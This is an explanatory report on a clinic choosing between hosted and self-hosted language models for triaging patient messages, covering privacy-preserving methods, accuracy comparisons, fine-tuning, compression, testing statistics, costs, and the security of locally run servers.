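*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the numbers harder to turn back into text. A small model on the customer's computer turns each token into a list of numbers. The software averages the lists in groups of four tokens, adds random noise and sends the result to the provider. The provider trains its own model to work from these noisy averages instead of text.

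Yoon and colleagues tested this on two sets of invented medical cases and one of legal cases. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.93 without noise. Methods that altered the text itself scored much lower, with 0.38 for paraphrasing and 0.28 for random word changes. Yoon and colleagues emphasise that their method can keep about 95% of the performance, but that figure comes from the legal cases. On one of the medical sets, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.59, a loss that would rule the method out for triage.

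When the researchers attacked their own system, they recovered about 1% of patients' ages and earlier illnesses and 10% of their symptoms. In one example, the attack turned a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis into a 28-year-old woman with asthma. They report similarly encouraging results against stronger attacks. Still, the provider's model got more than half of the diagnoses right from the same numbers, so those numbers must contain information about the symptoms. An attacker who put as much effort into training a model to extract the symptoms as the researchers put into extracting the diagnosis might recover much more than 10%.

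The method also leaves the answer readable to the provider. A label of "urgent" reveals little, but a drafted reply to Marta would describe her condition. The clinic could not use the method with a leading model unless the provider retrained that model to accept the numbers, and Yoon and colleagues have not tested the method with closed models.

### Asking a general question

A local model can also use delegation, which means keeping the private text and querying the hosted model only for knowledge the local model lacks. For Marta's message, the query might be, "Which symptoms after knee surgery suggest a blood clot, and how quickly does the patient need to be seen?" The hosted model returns general advice, and the local model applies it to what Marta wrote. Rewriting would instead send the hosted model a disguised version of her message.

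The best-known example is PAPILLON, which Siyan Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. They tested it on real chatbot conversations that contained personal details. The final answers were as good as the hosted model's own for 85.5% of the requests, but 7.5% of the personal details still reached the hosted model. The local model writes the question sent to the hosted model, so it can include a personal detail by mistake. For example, a question about "an organ builder with a swollen calf" would identify Marta.

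Yoon and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 system that divides the work differently from earlier ones. It first assesses how sensitive a request is. For some requests, one model then sketches the answer and the other refines it.

Delegation is the only method that would let the clinic use any leading model today, because it sends ordinary questions through an ordinary API and requires no changes from the provider. PAPILLON's figures are only a rough guide to how well this would work, since most chatbot requests are nothing like triage. A user who wants help with a cover letter needs the hosted model's writing skill, whereas the clinic needs a judgement about a particular patient.

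However, the clinic is asking the same question about every message, so it doesn't need to delegate 10,000 times. It could ask a leading model once to write detailed rules for recognising urgent messages, and have a nurse correct them. A local model would then apply the rules to every message. No personal details would leak, because the only request to the provider would contain none. But the local model would have to recognise without help that "out of breath on the stairs" matters more than the ladder. If it didn't, the leading model couldn't correct the label, because it would never receive the message.

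## How much accuracy is lost with a self-hosted model?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best hosted ones. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

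The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag also depends on what the tests measure. In May, Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, reported an average lag of four months since the start of the year. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

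*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public questions because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. No developer has seen the clinic's messages, so the longer lag may be the better guide for the clinic.

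### The model the clinic can run

These comparisons use the best open models regardless of size, and the best ones are very large. Kimi K3, an earlier model in Moonshot's series, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes of memory, while a top gaming GPU has 32 gigabytes. A clinic with one server has to choose from much smaller models.

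In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests.

The clinic cannot work out from a lag in months how many urgent messages it would miss. A model that is a year behind may do just as well if models were already very good at this kind of sorting two years ago, but a few months could matter if each new generation still catches dangerous messages that the last one missed. Comparisons on medical text are more useful here, although most of them use models from 2024 and 2025.

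### Finding facts that the text states

Small models do well when the answer is written in the text. *Who labels best?* tested this by comparing ways to fill in fixed fields from CT scan reports about pulmonary embolism, the blood clot in the lung that a doctor would fear in Marta's case. The best open-weight models and the best versions of GPT-4 both scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.92 for eight radiologists and 0.81 for a rule-based program.

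In the same study, open-weight models corrected 88.1% of the fields that the rules had got wrong, and the GPT-4 versions corrected 91.9%. This difference may be due to chance, since one at least this large would appear about 12% of the time if the two groups were equally good. The best method used the rules first and a language model only where they failed. It got 99.8% of the labels right and took one hour, compared with 8.1 hours for a typical open-weight model alone and 32.8 hours for the radiologists. However, these reports followed a template, unlike patients' messages.

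An eight-billion-parameter model can also do as well as a person at extracting information from clinical reports. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on reports of prostate scans and of breast, kidney and bone-marrow samples. With a single GPU and only 43 to 100 training reports for each of these four subjects, the model was not meaningfully worse than a second human annotator on any of them.

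Prompt wording can affect the comparison as much as the choice of model. *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction* extracted facts from mammography reports with open models on modest hardware, and found that results depended heavily on the prompt. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* compared a local seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with the hosted GPT-4.1 on artificial notes, but gave GPT-4.1 the prompts that had worked best for Mistral, which probably made GPT-4.1 look worse than it was. The clinic could easily make the opposite mistake by writing its prompt for a hosted model and trying it only once on a local one.

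A self-hosted model can match a hosted one and still be inadequate for the task. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* tested both models on finding mistakes in radiology reports, without examples or medical context, and found neither good enough to use.

### Judging urgency

Marta's message is harder for a model to interpret than a scan report because it never mentions a clot in her own leg. The model has to infer a possible clot from a hot, swollen calf and breathlessness after surgery.

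*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) studied tasks that need this kind of knowledge. Its 2,083 English-language cases came from an emergency department, and each included a short history of the illness, some patient details, and vital signs such as pulse. The models had to predict the triage level the hospital had recorded, from 1 (needs immediate lifesaving treatment) to 5 (needs only an examination). They also had to name the three most likely medical specialties and diagnoses.

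The researchers trained eight open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on about 1,250 of the cases. They tested these models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 420 other cases. The Claude models received only a prompt.

| Task | Best open model, prompt only | Best open model after training | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact triage level | 53.6% | 66.0% ± 1.7 | 62.7% |
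| Triage level, also accepting one level too urgent | 71.5% | 80.6% ± 2.6 | 82.5% |
| Medical specialties | 68.2% | 75.2% ± 1.6 | 71.0% |
| Diagnoses | 61.2% | 68.8% ± 3.4 | 74.4% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 63.6% | 74.0% ± 2.4 | 84.1% |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five repeats of the training. They don't include the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test, which alone gives Sonnet's 62.7% a margin of nearly five points either way. The table also shows the best of 24 combinations of model and training method, chosen by their results on the test cases, which inflates the open models' scores. Their 3.3-point lead on the exact triage level is therefore not firmly established. Sonnet's ten-point lead in finding at least one correct diagnosis is too large to explain this way.

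The open models' lead on specialties is also less impressive than it looks. Sonnet wrote the reference answers for that task from the patients' final diagnoses. The open models were trained on about 1,250 examples of how Sonnet assigns specialties, while Sonnet was tested without seeing the diagnoses or any examples.

Neither kind of model recognised the sickest patients reliably enough for a hospital to depend on it. Of the 33 patients at level 1 in the test, a trained Mistral model with seven billion parameters recognised eight. Sonnet recognised none, although it put 30 of them at level 2.

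*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani and Ho, 2026) reports a similar result for children in emergency care. After training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model made fewer clinically significant errors than GPT-4o, a hosted model from 2024. The small models in the study were most accurate when they were given a concise summary of the triage notes.

### Text too private to compare

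*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* is closer to the clinic's problem, because some of its data are real messages that patients sent through an American hospital's website. Given two messages, the model picks the more urgent one, so guessing would be right half the time. On 566 pairs of real messages, Qwen3-8B was right 68% of the time with only a prompt and 74% after training. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, improved from 68% to 77%. The trained Qwen model was right on 92% of pairs that differed greatly in urgency, but on only 64% of pairs that were similar in urgency.

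The researchers had to keep these messages on a machine with no internet connection, so they could not test a hosted model on them. *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* also lacks this comparison. It trained Llama and Mistral models on psychiatric notes but left out OpenAI's models because the notes were too sensitive to send. There is therefore the least evidence about how much accuracy is lost by self-hosting for the most private text, which organisations have the best reason to keep in-house.

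Among the open models in the psychiatric study, one specialised in mental health and another specialised in medicine showed no clear improvement over the general-purpose Llama 3.1, possibly because they were based on older versions of Llama. A model with "medical" in its name may therefore not be the best choice for the clinic.

A researcher who wants to sort interviews or survey answers by theme also needs a model to assign labels. Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, tested this kind of work on public tweets and news articles. Open models trained on labelled examples matched or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when those were only given a prompt, but did worse than a version of GPT-3.5 that had also been trained. Many of the studies in which small models do better compare a trained open model with an untrained hosted one. Some providers let customers train hosted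 models, but customers then have to upload their labelled examples.

Interviews are probably harder than tweets for small models to classify, because whether a remark belongs under a category such as "loss of trust in doctors" may depend on something the speaker said twenty minutes earlier.

### What separates wins from losses

In these studies, small models did best when the text contained the answer and the researchers had trained them on similar examples. Their disadvantage was clearest in diagnosis, where the model has to supply medical knowledge and choose among thousands of possible answers. The clinic's task is somewhere in between, because the model needs some medical knowledge to judge Marta's symptoms but has only two labels to choose from.

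Models may also be less accurate on longer text. In the message-ranking study, models generally scored higher on forum posts, which averaged 228 tokens, than on the hospital's messages, which averaged 511 tokens with the patient's record attached. But the forum posts had many more training examples, so length may not be the reason.

The triage studies used English text, so they provide little evidence about other languages. Small models tend to be weaker in languages that are rare in their training data. A clinic that receives messages in Finnish or Turkish should expect a larger accuracy gap than these figures show, and test for it.

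The hosted models in these comparisons are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and GPT-4o is older. Current hosted models are much stronger, but so are current small ones, and no study here shows which have improved more at triage.

### Training a model on the clinic's own labels

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a customer's own examples. For each message, the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the nurse's label more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained on each example three times.

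Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory. A popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. Suppose one such table, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces it with

W + s × B × A,

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and s is a fixed scaling number. Multiplied together, B and A give a table the same size as W, but they contain only 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many. Only those entries change during training.

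The effect can be large, especially for the smallest models. These are some of Zhang and colleagues' results for the exact triage level:

| Model | Parameters | Prompt only | LoRA | All parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 29.4% | 60.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 48.1% | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 53.6% | 65.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 53.6% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

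The largest Llama model was far ahead of the smallest before training but slightly behind it afterwards. When the researchers trained all the parameters, all eight models scored within about four points of one another. One explanation is that the recorded triage levels limited the scores more than the models did, since two nurses can reasonably give the same patient different levels and no model can predict which nurse was on duty. If so, a stronger hosted model would be limited in much the same way.

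Fine-tuning can also teach a model what a clinic means by "urgent". One clinic might want to see every request for an early prescription the same day, while another might leave them until the next morning. A clinic using a hosted model has to put such rules in the prompt, unless it fine-tunes that model too.

Training does not always help. In the message-ranking study, the researchers also trained MedGemma to assign each message one of six urgency levels, which is closer to what the clinic wants than comparing pairs. They scored how well the levels put urgent messages at the top of an inbox and kept them away from the bottom. After training, the score on real messages rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, and the score on an inbox of 30 invented messages fell from 0.54 to 0.27. Thirty messages make a weak test, but the clinic should check a trained model against the original before using it.

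The main difficulty for the clinic would be finding enough urgent examples. If one message in 20 is urgent, a nurse who labels 1,000 messages finds only about 50. Invented messages can add to these, but they need to sound like real patients wrote them. The message-ranking team asked a language model to write some and found that it could not match patients' tone and style, so the team had experts write them instead.

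### Compressing a model

Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation compresses the model by storing them with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits, plus some working memory. The 4-bit version would fit on a GPU that could hold only about seven billion parameters at 16 bits.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Suppose a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7. The software can use values spaced 0.1 apart, so it rounds both 0.3142 and 0.2718 to 0.3, making the first parameter smaller and the second larger. The model adds up thousands of such numbers at each step, so many of the rounding errors cancel out, but not all.

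Compressing a model usually causes only a small loss of accuracy on standard tests. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) tested several ways of compressing Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format lost no accuracy, and another lost 1–3%. Storing the parameters in 4 bits but doing the calculations in 16 bits worked about as well as the second 8-bit format.

Standard tests can understate the damage from compression, though. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) found that compression lowered Japanese scores by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests, but by 16% when people judged the models' answers to realistic prompts. The losses were largest in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. A one-word label leaves less room for this kind of damage than a written answer, but an average score still doesn't show whether the model has become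 less accurate on the rare urgent messages.

Published results often describe an uncompressed model. The study of errors in radiology reports, for example, ran Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits through another company's API. The model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at that precision. A hospital that installed a 4-bit copy would be using a somewhat different model from the one in the study.

The clinic can also combine compression with fine-tuning. Aljohani and Ho did this with QLoRA, which compresses the original parameters and then trains a LoRA addition on top of them. The training can make up for some of the rounding errors, because the addition learns to work with the compressed model. The clinic should still test the exact version it plans to run.

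### What four points of recall mean

Ten of the nurse's first 100 messages were urgent. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Suppose a larger sample shows it is 5%, so 500 of the 10,000 messages are urgent. A hosted model with a recall of 0.94 would miss 30 of them, and a local model with a recall of 0.90 would miss 50, a difference of 20 patients.

Accuracy would be a misleading way to choose between the three small programs that *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* compared on artificial complaints from emergency patients. A fine-tuned language model called DistilBERT was 96.4% accurate but found only 59.4% of the urgent cases. A much simpler program, which adds up a weight for each word, was 81.0% accurate but found 87.3% of them. Out of 500 urgent messages, DistilBERT would miss about 203 and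 the simpler program about 64, though the simpler program would also raise many more false alarms.

Such a program runs on any office computer, so it is worth including in the test. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* uses one as its baseline for judging the urgency of patients' messages. The clinic doesn't need a language model unless the model clearly beats this kind of program.

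The clinic also has to compare recall at a similar number of false alarms, since either model could find more urgent messages by flagging more. A model that assigns labels also produces a probability for "urgent", which the clinic's software can read when the model runs locally and which some hosted APIs also return. The clinic can then flag every message above a chosen probability, such as 20% instead of 50%. Suppose that, in 10,000 messages, this raised the local model's recall from 0.90 to 0.94 by flagging 300 more messages, 20 of them urgent. A nurse would need five extra hours to read them at a minute each, which the clinic might well accept.

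### Testing both models on the same messages

The clinic needs a set of labelled messages that it has not used for training, writing the prompt or choosing the probability threshold. The number of urgent messages in that set determines how precisely it can measure recall. If a model has a recall of p on n urgent messages, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

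With 200 urgent messages, the margin of error is 4.2 points either way for a recall of 0.90 and 3.3 points for 0.94. The two ranges overlap, so the clinic might conclude that it can't tell the models apart. To find 200 urgent messages, a nurse would have to label about 4,000 incoming messages, which would take about 33 hours at half a minute each.

Running both models on the same messages makes better use of this work. Suppose the results for the 200 urgent messages are as follows:

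| | Local model found it | Local model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model found it** | 178 | 10 |
| **Hosted model missed it** | 2 | 10 |

The hosted model found 188 of the 200 messages and the local model found 180, which gives recalls of 0.94 and 0.90. The difference comes entirely from the 12 messages on which the models disagreed, and the hosted model was right about 10 of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, which is the chance of getting at least 10 heads or at least 10 tails in 12 coin tosses.

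The margin on the four-point difference is about 3.4 points because the clinic tested the models on the same 200 urgent messages. With a separate set of 200 for each model, it would have been about 5.3. Some messages are hard for any model, and a shared test stops one model from looking worse because it happened to get more of them. This gain in precision depends on the models missing many of the same messages. If they never missed the same message, a shared test would be no more precise than separate ones.

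The same method makes Zhang and colleagues' small sample of level 1 patients more informative. Mistral found eight patients that Sonnet missed, and Sonnet found none that Mistral missed. If the two models were equally likely to miss each of these patients, all eight misses would fall on the same model only once in 128 times, so the difference is probably real for this pair of models. But the researchers described the analysis as exploratory, and it does not show that trained local models are generally better at recognising the sickest patients.

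The clinic can save more of the nurse's time if it only wants to know which model finds more urgent messages. Both models can label several thousand messages, and the nurse can read only those on which they disagree. This does not measure either model's recall, because the nurse would never see the urgent messages that both models missed. To estimate recall, she would still need to read a random sample of the messages that neither model flagged.

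Testing a hosted model on real messages means sending them to the provider, so the clinic needs the contract and the other legal steps in place first, even if it then decides to self-host. It could instead use invented messages that resemble what its patients write. If the clinic plans to mask messages for the hosted model, it should mask them in the test too, and give the local model the full text. Otherwise it would overlook any accuracy the hosted model loses through masking.

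### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The clinic does not have to accept every label from a local model. *On-Premise Clinical AI Reaches High Diagnostic Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that runs on a hospital's own servers and considers each case several times. The system accepts a diagnosis if it keeps reaching the same one, and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. On old intensive-care records covering seven diseases, it was right in about 90% of all cases. With a strict threshold for consistency, it kept 49.4% of the cases and diagnosed 98.9% of those correctly.

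Disagreement between models can serve the same purpose. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* examines it as a way to choose which patient inquiries a person should review. The clinic could run two small local models and have a nurse read every message they disagree on.

Neither method catches a mistake that the models make every time. If a model has not learned that breathlessness soon after knee surgery is dangerous, it may mark Marta's message "not urgent" on every run, and a second model with the same gap would give the same answer. The clinic can find such gaps by having a nurse regularly read a random sample of the messages marked "not urgent", including those that the models labelled the same way.

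## What does self-hosting cost, and how private is it?

For a job the size of the clinic's, self-hosting a model costs far more than paying a provider to run one. Most of the difference comes from staff time and idle hardware rather than electricity.

### How much memory a model needs

The clinic's choice of computer depends mainly on memory, because a model runs at a useful speed only if all its parameters fit into fast memory. The number of bytes they need is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

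Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because a "4-bit" file usually stores some of its parameters more precisely. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) gives exact sizes for four models in a common 4-bit format. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nine billion parameters and takes up 5.6 gigabytes instead of the predicted 4.5. The other three files are between 29% and 42% larger than predicted.

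The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Llama 3.3 70B stores about 0.33 megabytes of intermediate results per token, so a 500-token message needs about 0.16 gigabytes, and 50 processed at once need about 8 gigabytes. An hour-long interview of 12,000 tokens needs about 4 gigabytes.

| Machine | Model it can hold at 4 bits | Size of the model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 5.6 GB | Nothing, if the clinic already has one |
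| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small workstation with 128 GB | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | About 60 GB | $6,995 (October 2026) |
| Server with 16 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards, 96 GB each | Moonshot's Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | About 1,400 GB | $256,000 for the cards alone (September 2026) |

The laptop is slow but usable. Ibrahim and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 on a machine with a 2019 laptop processor, 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The average request took 4.7 seconds. At that pace, the clinic could label 10,000 messages in about 13 hours, though the clinic's messages might take more or less time than the test prompts.

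*NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) is the source for the workstation price. A version with half the memory costs $4,999, but running gpt-oss-120b on it would leave almost no memory for the operating system or the messages. *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers* (Parvez, 2026) is the source for the price of the graphics cards.

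These prices may not last, because a worldwide shortage of memory chips is pushing them up. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 at its launch and was still available for close to that in September. The RTX PRO 6000 reached $13,250 in June, 55% above its list price (Liu, 2026, *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*). By August it cost $16,000.

The price of a server may rise even after the customer has signed a contract. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports increases of that size months after customers had signed. Nvidia's largest customers expect to pay over 15% more for its servers from early 2027, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026).

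### What 10,000 messages cost

The clinic's messages come to 5 million tokens, at about 500 tokens each including the instruction. If a hosted model costs $10 per million input tokens, the input costs $50. The one-word answers add very little, but providers usually also charge for any reasoning the model does before answering. If it used 500 tokens of reasoning per message, at $50 per million output tokens, the clinic would pay another $250.

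A hosted open-weight model can be much cheaper. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, a catalogue that takes its figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter, lists some at $0.10 to $0.14 per million input tokens. At those prices, the clinic's job would cost less than a dollar. Inferse sells advertising to the companies it lists, so its figures are best treated as a rough guide.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of about 1.5 million real requests to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They would have cost 7,355 yuan at the official price and 4,577 yuan when software chose among several hosts. That is 31 to 49 yuan, or roughly $4 to $7, per 10,000 requests. Each request produced about 440 tokens of output, far more than a label needs.

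We can estimate when buying a machine would save money by assuming that the clinic builds a workstation around one RTX PRO 6000, spends $4,000 on the other parts and uses it for four years. The card draws 600 watts, according to *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The other figures are assumptions that a clinic can replace with its own.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
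|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $20,000 over four years | $5,000 |
| Setting up | 40 hours at $60, spread over four years | $600 |
| Updates and repairs | 4 hours a month at $60 | $2,880 |
| Electricity | 800 watts for 500 hours and 100 watts for the rest of the year, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $245 |
| Total | | $8,725 |

The hosted model costs half a cent per message, so its bill reaches $8,725 at about 1.7 million messages a year. A clinic that sorts 10,000 messages a month would pay a provider $600 a year. If the clinic's own workstation labelled one message per second, it would finish each month's messages in under three hours. It would be idle for the rest of the month, but that would barely reduce its total cost.

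Cheaper hardware would have a limited effect on this, because the staff time alone would equal the hosted bill for about 700,000 messages, even if the clinic's computer were free to buy and run. Compared with a hosted open model at $0.14 per million tokens, the clinic would need to label well over 100 million messages a year to break even on the $20,000 workstation.

This calculation somewhat understates the cost of using a hosted provider, because it leaves out the time spent negotiating the processor contract, watching for changes in retention terms and maintaining the masking software. If this work takes 40 more hours a year than the paperwork for a local model, the break-even point falls from 1.7 million messages to about 1.3 million, which is still far more than the clinic sends.

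Research interviews rarely reach such volumes either. A hundred hour-long transcripts contain about 1.2 million tokens, and sending them once to the expensive hosted model would cost $12.

Organisations spend much more when AI agents work all day on tasks such as programming. In *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, Morgan (2026), chief executive of Ollama, which makes free software for running open models, describes a financial company that spent 60% of its annual budget for a leading closed model in three months. The company then moved most of its engineering work to open models and cut its token costs by 30%. Morgan has a commercial interest in open models. The saving also came from changing models, which does not require owning the hardware.

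### What stays on the clinic's own machine

When the clinic runs the model itself, no provider receives Marta's message, but the clinic's own software may keep copies of it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with three free programs: llama.cpp, which runs the model and can share it with other computers, and LM Studio and Ollama, which make models easier to download and use. They used four models from Nvidia, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

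The researchers put a random code into each prompt, then searched for it in the computer's memory, the programs' files and answers to other users. Any code they found could have come only from that prompt.

After a single request, 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt remained in memory. When 12 users sent requests one after another, the researchers recovered 110 copies of text from 11 of them. The program makes several copies of a prompt while preparing it for the model. When a copy is no longer needed, the program marks that memory as free but doesn't overwrite it. Copies still remained when part of the calculation was moved to a GPU.

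The researchers then changed the program to erase prompts from some of the places where it stored them. This reduced the copies from 110 to 78 and the recovered text by 69%, but the researchers could still recover text from the same 11 users. Erasing one large store of intermediate results slowed requests by less than 0.6%. The main difficulty was therefore finding every copy, rather than the time erasing took.

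An attacker would need a program running on the same machine under the same user account to read these copies. Such a program could probably also open the file with all 10,000 messages, so the leftover copies add little risk for the clinic. They matter more on a shared machine whose users do not store their documents there. After stopping the server program, the researchers found no copies in the memory they were examining. They do not claim that the text was physically erased, but the clinic can easily stop the program and switch off the machine after each batch.

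More seriously, LM Studio's default configuration wrote prompts to an ordinary text file, where the researchers could still read them days later. When they switched off the setting "logSensitiveData" and restarted the program, the prompts no longer appeared in any file they checked. They found no prompts in Ollama's files. Neither program sent prompts off the machine during the tests, which included 205 sessions with Ollama.

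Sharing a model among several users can also expose one user's conversation to another. The server program in llama.cpp can optionally save a conversation for the user to continue later. In all 200 attempts, a second user with their own valid key could load the first user's saved conversation, and in 126 of those the model repeated the first user's secret code. The rate varied widely by model, from once in 50 attempts for Microsoft's to every attempt for Google's and Alibaba's.

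Response times also showed whether someone had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, as they did at some hosted providers. With Qwen3.5, the answer began after 47 milliseconds if that beginning was in the shared cache and after 1,150 milliseconds if it wasn't.

These two findings hardly affect the clinic, because a single program sends all its requests. They matter more for a university that runs one server for several research teams. The university can leave off the feature for saved conversations and give each team its own copy of the server program, though separate copies use more memory.

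Ibrahim and colleagues tested particular versions and reported the flaws to the developers, so later versions may behave differently. The clinic can repeat the basic check by sending an invented message containing an unusual word and then searching the disk for that word.

### Servers open to the internet

A server that accepts requests from anyone is a bigger danger than leftover copies. Ollama does not require a password. This does little harm on an ordinary installation, which accepts requests only from the same computer. However, many guides tell people to change that setting so that colleagues can use the model, and the official package for Docker, a popular tool for running server software, accepts outside requests by default. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then reach the model.

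For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for such servers nearly every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total and 16,059 on the last day, 53% more than on the first. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and a tenth appeared on at least 90 days. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 in July 2026, but they used a commercial search engine, so their count can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure growth.

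Few owners updated their software. For each of five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version from before the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of these addresses were running a fixed version. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, though some of their owners may have closed the server to outsiders or moved it to a new address.

A stranger who finds an open server can use it for free or delete its models. Reading Marta's message would normally take a further step, such as exploiting a flaw in an old version to run other programs on the machine. Attackers do try such steps. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, built a decoy that imitates several kinds of AI server and caught three sources sending it a program designed to steal cloud-service passwords. They note that search engines for internet-connected machines list a new server within hours.

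These counts do not show how often self-hosting goes wrong. Some of the addresses probably belong to other researchers' decoys, and many others to hobbyists with nothing confidential on the machine. According to Morgan, about 10 million developers use Ollama each month. If that figure is roughly right, the open servers are a fraction of 1% of installations. But most installations are presumably on personal computers behind a home or office router, and the open share is likely to be higher among servers that several people use.

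The clinic can easily avoid this mistake. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends restricting the model to requests from its own machine where possible, and requiring a login or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for approved users, for any remote access. The clinic's triage program can run on the same computer as the model, so no other computer needs access. To test the restriction, a colleague can try to connect from home, which should fail.

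### A small clinic against a large provider

A large provider has specialists on duty day and night, while the clinic may have one part-time IT worker who installs updates once a month. That delay is becoming more dangerous because a published fix also reveals the flaw, and attackers no longer need much skill to exploit it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The update rates for Ollama suggest that many people who run their own models would install fixes too late.

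The clinic, however, can disconnect the machine from the internet, which no provider can do. A model needs no connection once it is on the disk, so staff can transfer the messages over the internal network or on an encrypted drive. An attacker would then have to break into the clinic first. A provider has to accept requests over the internet, and it holds text from so many customers that thieves and foreign governments have good reason to attack it.

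The clinic also has to protect Marta's original message whichever model it uses, so sending a copy to a provider adds a second place where attackers could find it. This is a strong argument for self-hosting, but only if the new machine doesn't give attackers an easier way into the clinic's network.

On security alone, a carefully configured machine that is kept offline is probably safer than a hosted model. The security chief of a consulting firm described the choice to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". If the clinic would leave the machine online and forget to update it, a provider with zero data retention is probably safer.

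### Renting a machine

The clinic could instead rent a computer with a suitable GPU from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on it, paying only for the time the job takes. At one message per second, sorting 10,000 messages takes under three hours. If the machine costs $3 an hour, the bill is less than $10.

The cloud company can in principle read the machine's memory unless the clinic uses confidential computing, but it normally has no reason to. It does not log prompts to detect misuse, because it is renting out a computer rather than running a model. The clinic has to delete the disk afterwards, or the file of messages may stay there while the clinic keeps paying for storage.

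Rented servers can be set up wrongly too. Of the addresses that Xu and colleagues could classify by their registered names, 57% belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Some of these companies offer a ready-made Ollama server that a customer can start with a few clicks, but the customer may not realise who else can reach it.

### Regional hosts

A European clinic can also choose a European host, which makes the rules on data transfers easier to meet, especially if the host has no American parent or operations. If the host runs the model, the clinic needs less technical skill.

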